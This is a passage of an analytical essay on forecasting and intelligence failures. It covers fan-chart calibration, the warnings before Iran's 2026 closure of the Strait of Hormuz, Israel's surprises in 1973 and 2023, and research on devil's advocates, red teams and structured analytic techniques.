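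The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* describes how to check a fan chart's calibration band by band, which is impossible for a scenario with no probability. After publishing a high-inflation scenario, the Bank can say that it warned of the danger if inflation reaches 10 percent, or that the scenario was only an illustration if inflation stays at 2 percent. Its officials might be just as overconfident as they were before the probabilities were removed, and outsiders would have no way to show it.

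Publishing past errors, as Bernanke suggests, would let readers work out a typical spread for themselves, but they would lose the committee's own view of current risks, which the fans showed. In May 2021 the committee called the risks balanced. In November 2022 a deputy governor, Dave Ramsden, described a "historically large skew" towards higher inflation in the fan (quoted in Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*). Readers can see from the two fans that the committee gave high inflation extra weight only after it had arrived. A written discussion of risks might have made that much less clear.

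The Bank could publish scenarios and give each a rough probability, along with the probability that none of them happens. That last probability matters because committees can only write scenarios about dangers they have thought of, and in early 2021 few people would have proposed one in which gas prices rose sixfold. The Bank could also state the chance of inflation above 5 percent and above 10 percent, which the fan charts left unclear. Since the nine committee members might struggle to agree on such figures, the Bank could publish each member's estimates without names, as the Federal Reserve already does with its policymakers' economic projections.

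## The Strait of Hormuz, 2026: warnings that decision-makers discounted

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and within days Iran had stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is a channel between Iran and Oman, 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest, that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. By 8 March oil cost more than $100 a barrel.

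American analysts misjudged Cuba, Iran in 1978 and Iraq. In 2026 many analysts expected Iran to use the strait as leverage, but President Trump and his advisers appear to have gone to war as if it would stay open or be easy to reopen. The White House denies this. The relevant assessments are still classified, and much of the inside account comes from anonymous officials.

### From the 2025 strikes to the closure

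| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The United States bombs Iran's main nuclear sites; Iran threatens the strait but leaves it open |
| Mid-February 2026 | Iran's Revolutionary Guard holds live-fire drills named "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz" |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack and kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| Early March | Iran attacks merchant ships and declares the strait closed; tanker traffic falls almost to zero |
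| 8 April | The two sides agree a ceasefire |
| 13 April | The United States blockades Iranian ports |
| 17 April | Iran announces that the strait is open, then closes it again |
| 17 June | Trump and Iran's president sign a memorandum to end the war |

Traffic then recovered to about 40 tankers a day, the most since the war began, according to CNA's *Tanker traffic slows in Strait of Hormuz after US and Iran clashes* (2026). The recovery ended when fighting resumed in July, and Reuters' *Oil Tanker Traffic Through Hormuz at Near Standstill as Attacks Strain MoU* (2026) reported on July 9 that tanker traffic had almost stopped again.

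The dispute was still unresolved in early December. Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council as saying on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. The conditions include lifting the blockade and sanctions and paying for war damage. Trump had said three days earlier that he no longer needed an agreement.

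Calling the strait "closed" in November would overstate the disruption. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports that the US Navy was helping about 32 ships a day to cross late that month, compared with an average of 138 crossings a day in 2025. Gulf producers exported about 80 percent as much oil in November as before the war, and about two-thirds of it went through the strait in US-protected convoys, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. But the International Monetary Fund's tracker recorded only two crossings on 15 November. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026) attributes such gaps between counts largely to ships that switch off their transponders to avoid attack. A forecast that Iran would close the strait came true in March on any reasonable definition, but its score for November would depend on which count the evaluator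 used.

### What analysts and war-gamers expected

In 2025 the intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran's forces were capable of disrupting shipping through the strait. Senator Ron Wyden read the statement aloud at a hearing on 18 March 2026, transcribed in CNN's *U.S. Senate Intel Committee Hearing on "Worldwide Threats"* (2026), and said that the agencies had "actually predicted" the crisis. He gave them too much credit, because the statement describes what Iran could do without indicating how likely Iran was to do it, much like the CIA's memorandum on North Korean capabilities in June 1950.

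Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, came closer to a forecast at the same hearing. *Intelligence Officials Tell Senator King* (2026), a release from Senator Angus King's office, quotes her as saying that the agencies had long assessed that Iran "would likely hold the Strait of Hormuz as leverage". On the official American scale, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. But a country can use a strait as leverage by threatening to close it, as Iran had done for two decades, so even this wording does not clearly mean that a closure was likely.

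The results of war games were plainer. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with former officials who had played through conflicts with Iran. They said the games had repeatedly led to the conclusion that Iran would close the strait in response to a major American attack. Dennis Ross, a senior official under President Obama, said players had focused on the strait first "without exception". The officials were recalling the games after the event, and a game shows only how Americans expect Iran to behave. Still, John Bolton, who was national security adviser in Trump's first term and wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, also recalls that the strait was central to every discussion of doing so.

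The Miami Herald's *US Intel Said Iran War Unlikely to Trigger Regime Change* describes a classified National Intelligence Council assessment from February 2026, based on accounts from two unnamed people. The council judged that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power in Iran, even if the attackers killed the current leaders. It considered no opposition group strong or united enough to take over, and expected the establishment to try to preserve continuity. On 8 March Iran's leading clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him.

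The assessment mattered for the strait because a government that survived could keep the shipping lanes closed. It has held up better than the 1978 judgment that Iran was not in a revolutionary situation. But people had some reason to doubt it at the time, because the agencies had twice misjudged how long a government would survive an attack, which was also the question in February. They had expected the Afghan government to last longer than it did in 2021, and Kyiv to fall quickly in 2022.

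### Why officials expected the strait to stay open

In June 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Fox Business that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. Iran exported its own oil through the strait, so it seemed to have as much to lose as anyone. But Iran closed the strait selectively. Ships carrying its oil kept sailing for weeks, until the American blockade in April. Iran also let some other countries' ships through and charged some of them tolls in Chinese currency, according to *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations.

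Even a complete closure might have made sense to Iran's leaders. Closing the strait looks ruinous compared with continuing to trade, but less so to a government that expects its enemies to overthrow it anyway. In late 2011 Obama secretly warned Khamenei that interfering with the strait would bring a severe military response, and Iran backed down. The threat worked because Iran could avoid the punishment by leaving the strait alone. By the time Iran closed it in 2026, the United States and Israel had killed Khamenei and Trump had called for the government's fall, so restraint offered Iran's leaders much less protection.

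The economic argument also depended on which weapons Iran would use. Most analysts thought Iran would lay dozens or hundreds of mines, which would also endanger its own tankers. Iran laid fewer mines than they expected, perhaps because American forces attacked its minelaying boats. It relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones, whose operators can choose which ships to hit. In June 2025 Admiral Brad Cooper, who would later command US forces in the Middle East, told senators about mine warfare and minesweeping but did not mention drones.

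US Central Command announced on October 25 that it had cleared the main shipping lanes of mines. That month, merchant ships reported more than 30 attacks in and around the strait, the most in any month of the war, according to an analysis cited in Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise*.

People with knowledge of the discussions told The Wall Street Journal, in an article that appears in To Vima, that Trump also believed Tehran would give way before it closed the strait. The New York Times suggests that he may have expected the government to fall first. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had assured him that this was possible, and in January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president with little difficulty. Both beliefs conflicted with the council's assessment. Iran also needed only days to stop the shipping, so even a government that was going to give way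 or collapse within a month could have closed the strait first.

Finally, Iran had left the strait open in June 2025. According to several sources in Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues' *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz*, this had strengthened officials' belief that Iran would not hurt itself by closing the strait. But the 2025 strikes targeted nuclear facilities, while the 2026 attack threatened the government's survival. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, thinks this difference is why Iran closed the strait.

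Suppose an official in early 2025 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Iran would close the strait after any major attack, a 50 percent chance that it would do so only if its government's survival were at stake, and a 30 percent chance that it never would. The chance of a closure in a war to overthrow the government is then 70 percent. Iran's restraint in June eliminates the first possibility but lowers that chance only to 63 percent. An official who had never thought of the second possibility would be left with "never" and would rule out a closure, even though Iran's restraint was very weak evidence against a closure in such a war.

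The February drills should have raised the estimate again, but probably not by much. Iran had often harassed ships and threatened to close the strait without closing it, and a government that only wanted to deter an attack would also have held and publicised drills. The New York Times calls the exercise "a flashing red warning light", but that judgement is easier to make in hindsight.

### Several reassurances that failed together

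These beliefs rested on another, that American forces could reopen the strait if Iran closed it. Cooper had told senators that they could do so in "weeks and months". Pollack, who has run simulations of such a war, thinks it would take at least one Army division on the Iranian coast to hunt for boats, mines, missiles and drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* describes classified assessments from May 2026 which found that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. American planners had been short of bunker-busting bombs and had often sealed the entrances instead of destroying the sites. The convoys had restored much of the oil trade by November, so the belief had some basis, but it was far too optimistic about how long reopening the strait would take and how safe the crossing would be.

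An official with several such reassurances could easily feel safer than the evidence justified. Suppose, using made-up figures, that there is a 70 percent chance that the Iranian government will collapse or give way in time, a 70 percent chance that it will otherwise choose to leave the strait open, and a 70 percent chance that American forces could quickly reopen it. If these safeguards are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 percent. But the real safeguards were not independent, because a government that survives an attempt to overthrow it has a strong motive to close the strait and has probably kept many of its missiles. If the failure of the first safeguard gives each of the others an 80 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 19 percent.

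### What the administration says it planned

The White House and the Pentagon deny that they ignored the danger. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, said that the Pentagon had planned for decades for a closure and that the administration had included one in its own planning well before the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the claim that officials had underestimated the effect on the strait "patently ridiculous". Gabbard and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told senators that their agencies had regularly briefed the administration on Iran's likely response and that the Pentagon had prepared accordingly, according to The Washington Times (2026).

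Unnamed officials support part of this defence and contradict the rest.

| Question | On the record | From unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone warn Trump? | Gabbard and Ratcliffe say he received constant intelligence, but will not describe what they told him about the strait | General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned him in several briefings |
| What did Trump expect? | The White House says he knew Iran would try to stop shipping | He thought Tehran would probably capitulate first |
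| Was there a plan? | The White House and Pentagon say there was | Top officials told lawmakers in classified briefings that they had not planned for a closure |
| Could the Navy escort tankers in March? | Energy Secretary Chris Wright: "We're simply not ready" | The Pentagon thought escorts too dangerous |

Caine reportedly mentioned drones and missiles as well as mines, so the president had been told about the right weapons. Trump's remark that "nobody" had expected what happened is weaker evidence of ignorance than some senators suggested, because in the words Wyden read out, Trump was talking about Iran's strikes on the Gulf states, not the strait.

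Wright's admission is the most useful evidence in the table because he made it publicly, while defending the war. It is compatible with the claim that a plan existed, since the military can have a plan without having ships free to carry it out. He said American forces were focused on destroying Iran's weapons first.

The administration may also have expected a closure and judged it worth accepting. Officials said that the disruption would be temporary and that removing the Iranian threat would benefit the economy in the long run. If so, Trump made a decision about risk, and the forecast was not the problem. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, gives reasons to doubt this. An administration that expected serious retaliation would probably have sent more missile defences to the Gulf, given priority to attacking the Revolutionary Guard's small boats, and avoided alienating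 the European allies whose help it later sought. This evidence does not depend on leaks, but some of it has other explanations, such as the need for missile interceptors in Asia.

### A failure of intelligence or of its use

RUSI's analysts conclude that Trump considered the risk to the strait and then played it down, relying on instinct and a small circle of advisers. They write that the intelligence agencies succeeded in finding targets but lacked influence over the decision to attack. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* reaches a similar conclusion. It describes "permission capture", in which accurate warnings reach the president but he prefers the people who tell him he can act.

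The Just Security article rejects the more forgiving interpretation that Trump faced conflicting advice and made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. It does so because senior officials had flatly dismissed Netanyahu's case for regime change, which Ratcliffe reportedly called "farcical". That is a good argument about regime change but a weaker one about the strait. Caine reportedly warned of a closure but also expressed confidence that American forces could cripple Iran's navy and missile arsenal, and he did not recommend for or against war. A listener could have concluded in good faith that the danger was real but manageable.

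Ewers and Tabatabai agree that planners had long foreseen a closure, and they question whether Trump took the planners' findings seriously. They also list mistakes the analysts made. Most analysts expected Iran to close the strait only as a last resort, because it needed to export oil and did not want to alienate China. Analysts expected Iran's allied militias to do more of the fighting than they did. They also thought Iran would spare Gulf states it regarded as uninvolved, such as Oman, but Iran attacked all six Gulf states on the first day of the war.

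These mistakes make it harder to say that intelligence performed well. "Last resort" is close to Rubio's "economic suicide", so officials who discounted an early closure were partly repeating what many experts believed, though Ewers and Tabatabai had warned in 2020 that Tehran was reducing its dependence on the strait. The evidence still points mainly to officials' failure to use the warning, because a closure was a familiar scenario and the president had reportedly heard about it from his most senior military adviser. But the experts' errors about when and how Iran would act made the warning easier to dismiss.

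This conclusion depends heavily on leaks, and officials who talk to reporters after a war has gone badly have a motive to say they saw it coming. Just Security proposes that Congress receive a record of what the agencies judged before any use of force, including their confidence, their dissents and the assumptions behind the administration's theory of success. Such a record would show whether anyone gave Trump a probability that the strait would close, and whether that estimate distinguished a limited strike from a war to overthrow the government.

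## Israel, 1973 and 2023: red teams and devil's advocates put to the test

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, a day after Israeli military intelligence rated the probability of war as low. Israel then set up an office to argue against its own intelligence judgments. That office still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, invaded southern Israel and surprised the army completely.

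Such an office is a devil's advocate, which argues against the prevailing judgment whether or not its staff agree with it. A red team is assigned to attack a plan or judgment, or to reason as the adversary would. Inquiries into failed forecasts often recommend one or the other, and Israel had both in 2023.

### The Concept

Before the 1973 war, Israeli analysts relied on an assumption that became known as "the Concept". It had two premises and a conclusion:

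1. Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple its main air bases.
2. Syria would not start a major war without Egypt.
3. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so neither country would attack soon.

The argument was valid, and its second premise held, since Syria attacked only alongside Egypt. The first premise had once been well founded, because a highly placed Egyptian source had supplied evidence for it. But in autumn 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. He planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, so he did not need to reach Israel's air bases. Ynet's Hebrew article *בין שני מחדלים* ("Between Two Failures") points out that Israeli intelligence did not foresee such a limited operation.

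Israeli analysts explained the Egyptian build-up along the canal as an exercise. Shmuel Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025) that American intelligence accepted this explanation and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like independent confirmation.

On 5 October military intelligence acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment looked like preparation for an attack, but still called the probability that Egypt meant to fight "low", without giving a number. Israel's small standing army depended on reservists, and calling them up was expensive, but losing the first days of a war would be far worse. A 10 percent chance of attack could have justified a partial call-up, while a reader who took "low" to mean 1 percent might reasonably have waited. Early the next morning the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence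 service, reported that a source expected war that day. The war began in the early afternoon, before most reservists could reach the front.

In spring 1973 the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war, while the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, considered it unlikely. No war came, which made it harder to argue with Zeira in October.

A commission under Shimon Agranat, president of the Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed intelligence officers for clinging to the Concept and explaining away the warning signs in the final days before the war. It also found Zeira had no basis for assuring the army that he could always give it enough warning to call up the reserves. The commission accepted that the Concept's first premise might have been correct in its time, but said analysts should have re-examined it as Egypt's politics and weapons changed.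 It recommended that Elazar, Zeira and several other officers lose their posts.

The commission also heard that Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, had written two papers in the first days of October arguing that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not send them on to intelligence headquarters.

### The office that argues the opposite

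The government had relied almost entirely on military intelligence for its estimates, so the reforms gave it other sources. The Mossad and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, got new research departments that could send their own estimates directly to political leaders (Bar 2024, *7 October*). Military intelligence also created a unit to challenge its mainstream view. According to Al Majalla, the unit dates from 1974 and is formally called the Department of Control. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, roughly Aramaic for "the opposite turns out to be true".

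*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, describes how the office worked. Its staff were experienced officers whom other analysts respected. They criticised the research division's papers and wrote their own papers arguing the opposite. They also examined possible sudden changes for the worse, even when nobody considered them likely. Their memoranda went directly to the head of military intelligence and to all the main decision-makers. On paper, the office was independent of the analysts it criticised.

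Bar writes that by October 2023 the office had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and had lost its relevance. Consensus had also replaced competition between the agencies.

### Hamas and the captured plan

In 2023 Israeli officers assumed that Hamas was deterred. The army's official summary of its inquiries, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), describes an incorrect assumption that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Officials thought the group cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting. Hamas encouraged this belief by staying out of rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Like the Shah's restraint in 1978, Hamas's restraint supported a belief that evidence might not disprove until it was too late.

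Israel had far more specific evidence in 2023 than in 1973. It had a version of Hamas's invasion plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall". The chronology below draws mainly on Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. The Shin Bet's finding comes from Michigan Public (2025), and the July warning comes from Lawfare.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Israel obtains an early version of the plan; the Shin Bet does not consider it realistic |
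| May 2022 | Military intelligence obtains a detailed version |
| 2022 | The army's Operations Directorate holds two discussions of it and takes no new measures |
| November 2022 | A Southern Command document of about 60 pages gives a large above-ground attack one page, and calls it a "raid" |
| July 2023 | A noncommissioned officer warns that Hamas intends a massacre in the border communities |
| Late September 2023 | Red teams report that Hamas is not seeking escalation |
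| 7 October 2023 | Hamas attacks, kills nearly 1,200 people and takes 251 hostages |

Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it to build up its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon. This reading was defensible, because armies write and rehearse many plans they never use. But Southern Command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, and more than 6,000 people crossed on 7 October, according to Ynet. So the officers had ruled out both the timing and the scale of the attack.

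An invasion could do so much harm that even a very small chance of one could have justified stationing more troops on the border. Ynetnews reports that some senior officers who read Hamas's plan in the final year did not know that its core dated from 2018. According to people familiar with the discussions, Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff from January 2023, says he learned of it only after the war began.

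According to The Jerusalem Post, the army later learned from captured documents and interrogations that Hamas had come close to a mass invasion three times before 7 October 2023, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Israeli intelligence missed all three. Each time, the absence of an attack would have looked like further proof that deterrence worked.

### What the devil's advocate wrote, and who read it

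The head of the devil's advocate office says he warned of a coming confrontation four times in September 2023. He gave this account after the attack, in a letter of 3 December that Channel 12 obtained and The Times of Israel summarised in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September challenging the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He made the same case at an annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and the next day at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

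He argued that Hamas would soon "launch a confrontation with Israel" because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. This was a substantial argument about why Hamas would act soon. But a confrontation could have meant rocket fire, and the published part of the letter does not mention an invasion or the Jericho Wall plan. A commander who accepted the argument completely might have prepared the missile defences and left the border as it was.

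According to the letter, the two papers "were widely distributed among all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". If that is accurate, the decision-makers received the papers but may not have read them, and no public evidence shows that anyone wrote a reply or changed a deployment because of them. *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, in the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle, reports the army's own finding that over the years there were "no meaningful attempts" to question its perceptions of Gaza. Either the investigators did not count the office's papers as meaningful, or they were describing the longer period before September.

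Readers also had a rational reason to take little notice, because a devil's advocate is expected to disagree and its disagreement therefore carries little information. Suppose the office dissents 95 percent of the time when the consensus that no attack is coming is wrong, and 80 percent of the time when it is right. A reader who gives an attack a 5 percent chance should raise that only to about 6 percent after a dissent. If an ordinary analyst openly breaks with colleagues 40 percent of the time when they are wrong and 5 percent of the time when they are right, that analyst's dissent should raise the figure to about 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an official dissenter has to persuade through the content of the argument, which readers must take time to examine.

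The red teams had the opposite defect. According to Ynetnews, the army set them up in the weeks before the attack to re-examine its core assumptions, including that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically. Further conclusions were due in November. Ynetnews describes a team working under the head of Southern Command that also concluded that Hamas was deterred. Such agreement should have reassured a reader only if the team was likely to disagree when the consensus was wrong.

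The most accurate known challenge came from someone with no official duty to dissent. The noncommissioned officer who warned in July belonged to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, and had studied Hamas's training exercises. Shortly before the attack, she wrote in an email that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the officer told her it was a "completely imaginary scenario" and put off a discussion until after the Jewish holidays, the last of which fell on the day of the attack.

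### What is still in dispute

That officer contests the army's account. In court documents described in Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026), he argues that he himself ordered the search for Hamas exercises and that he wrote to the noncommissioned officer to raise the assessment, not lower it. He also says he called the discussion to challenge the prevailing view, though he did not invite the dissenter. He denies that warning of war was his division's responsibility. The army holds him personally responsible for errors that night and earlier.

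Responsibility for the belief that Hamas was deterred is also disputed. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu says that security chiefs misled him and withheld information. Ynet's *השפעה ישירה על החלטת חמאס* ("A Direct Influence on Hamas's Decision") cites a directive in Netanyahu's handwriting that Hamas was deterred. It also quotes a paper from his office that lists postponing confrontations and preserving Hamas as an effective, restrained governing authority in Gaza among political leaders' instructions. If that account is right, an intelligence officer who challenged the assessment was also challenging government policy. Stein (2024) likewise adds leaders' worldviews and political priorities to the usual psychological and organisational explanations.

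The inquiries are incomplete. Bob's *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* reports that a later review found the army must redo five of its own investigations. Another review, led by the retired general Roni Numa, has examined the handling of Jericho Wall. Numa told an audience in June 2026 that "we failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas", according to Israel National News. Neither review covers the political leadership as an independent state commission could.

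The main pattern is clear despite the uncertainty about individuals. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Ynet that in 1973 many people in military intelligence warned of war and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong, which he calls "intolerable conformity". The reforms that followed the 1973 war were designed to get a minority view past a stubborn chief, so they were less suited to an organisation in which hardly anyone held one.

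### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have compared people who are told to disagree with people who really do. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) had small groups discuss a case while one member argued for a minority position. In some groups that member appeared to believe the position, and in others the experimenters had openly assigned the member to play devil's advocate. The sincere minority stimulated more original ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment published the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

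These two studies measured what people thought about, but a group can have original thoughts and still reach the wrong answer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, tested whether a group looks for evidence against its preferred option, which is closer to an analyst's work. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start, others contained a real minority, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information. Much of the effect arose because groups that disagreed were less sure of themselves and so more willing to look at contrary evidence.

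In a later experiment that measured correct answers, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem. Each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate became apparent only when they combined it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never found the right candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every one of them began with a wrong preference. Dissent can therefore help even when the dissenter is wrong, which matters because a government cannot know in advance which dissenter is right.

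An assigned devil's advocate still appears to be better than no critic, though worse than someone who really disagrees. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that, compared with groups that simply sought consensus, groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations on a business problem, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to accept the group's decision. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments also found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's advice alone.

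The participants in these experiments were mostly students or managers who met once and had no careers at stake. In an intelligence service, a sincere dissenter may be punished for disagreeing, as two CIA analysts apparently were when they questioned Curveball. An assigned devil's advocate is better protected, because everyone knows that disagreeing is part of the job. The experiments leave out that advantage, so they probably understate what a devil's advocate can contribute in a service that punishes dissent.

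### Structured techniques, and what happened when researchers tested them

A service can also try to change how each analyst reasons. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures for doing this, such as listing key assumptions or imagining that a forecast has already failed. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and every significant item of evidence, then rates each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation does not help to choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

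Applied to Gaza, a small table of this kind might have looked as follows.

| Evidence by September 2023 | If Hamas is deterred | If Hamas is secretly preparing a large attack |
|---|---|---|
| It stays out of Islamic Jihad's fights with Israel | Consistent | Consistent |
| It has a detailed invasion plan | Consistent, if the plan is for building up its forces | Consistent |
| Its fighters rehearse capturing communities and bases | Consistent, but less expected | Consistent |
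| It improves its means of attacking border sensors | Consistent, but less expected | Consistent |

The first row would have been instructive, because officers treated Hamas's restraint as strong evidence of deterrence, though a group preparing a surprise would show the same restraint. The remaining rows show the technique's limits. No row flatly contradicts the belief that Hamas is deterred, so a count of inconsistencies would not have overturned it. The weight of the last two rows depends on how much less expected the evidence is if Hamas is deterred, and analysts who believed in deterrence would have supplied those ratings.

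Experiments have given this technique little support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) tested it on 24 professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence. The technique reduced people's tendency to give extra weight to evidence for a view they already favored, but only among those without intelligence experience.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, gave 50 working intelligence analysts a problem with a correct probabilistic answer and randomly assigned them either to use the technique or to work as they liked. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*,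 found in a similar comparison that the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100 percent, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent.

These experiments used small samples and artificial problems with the evidence already laid out. Real analysts also have to think of the hypotheses, and a technique that forces someone to write down "Hamas is preparing an invasion" might help in a way that the experiments could not detect. That is a reason to test the technique on problems where analysts must come up with the hypotheses themselves, but it doesn't show that the technique works. Ynet notes that Israeli intelligence had used competing hypotheses and red teams for years before the 2023 attack, and some reviews since then recommend more of both.

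In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) also object that these techniques usually push against one kind of error, such as overconfidence, without first checking whether the analysts are prone to it. If analysts are already too cautious, pushing against overconfidence makes their judgments worse. Calibration training, by contrast, starts by measuring which way a person errs.

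The evidence from Gaza on the night before the 2023 attack suggests a more modest use for structured analysis, which is to make officers consider warning signs together. Ynet's *עכשיו ניתן לפרסם* ("Now It Can Be Published") lists at least five signs that reached military intelligence and Southern Command. Dozens of SIM cards came on in Gaza, rocket and anti-tank units showed unusual activity, senior Hamas figures moved, and the group's military commander went down into a tunnel. Officers found a reassuring explanation for each. If each sign was twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night, and the signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 32, raising a 1 percent chance of attack to 24 percent. Real signs overlap, so the true factor would be smaller. But an officer who dismissed them one at a time would have stayed at 1 percent, and a single sheet listing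 all five might have prevented that.

### Two American red teams

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts use the agency's secret files to write rival estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Critics on a presidential advisory board had argued that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet strategic objectives, which became famous as "Team B".

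Pipes's panel made the serious criticism that the analysts were mirror-imaging, by assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. American estimates in the 1960s had also predicted fewer Soviet missiles than Moscow went on to build. But the panel's own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was about 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. CIA analysts later reasoned the same way about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

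Team B was independent of the CIA, but its organisers chose members who already took a grim view of Soviet intentions. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised this imbalance in 1978. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' major estimates since the mid-1970s had overstated how fast Moscow would modernise its missile and bomber forces, so Team B was urging analysts further in the direction in which they were already wrong. A red team with a fixed opinion improves a forecast only if someone has correctly guessed which way the forecast errs.

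The red team of 2011 was smaller and had a narrower question. The CIA had traced a courier to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there, but nobody had seen him clearly. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, insisted that analysts with no stake in the case test it, and they had about two days to do so. The CIA's lead analysts were at least 90 percent sure he was there, while the red team's lowest estimate was about 40 percent. President Obama said he treated the odds as even, and he ordered the raid that killed bin Laden on 2 May. Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012) and Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012) reconstruct the episode from interviews.

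The red team's lowest estimate, 40 percent, scored worse on the outcome than an estimate of 90 percent, with a squared error of 0.36 against 0.01, but one event cannot show whose probabilities were better. The exercise was still useful because it showed the president that the case for a raid did not depend on the CIA's most confident analysts being right. Leiter argued that even a 40 percent chance was far better than any lead in the previous ten years had offered. The president could learn this because the red team gave numbers and reported while the decision was still open.

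### What a challenge needs in order to change a judgment

Comparing these cases suggests that four conditions matter. They are inferences from a few episodes, except for sincerity, which has direct experimental support.

A challenger needs **access** to both the evidence and the decision-maker. The 2011 team had both. In 2023 the analyst who knew Hamas's exercises best was absent from the discussion of her warning, and the chief of staff did not know the plan existed. Access alone was not enough for the devil's advocate office, whose papers apparently went to everyone.

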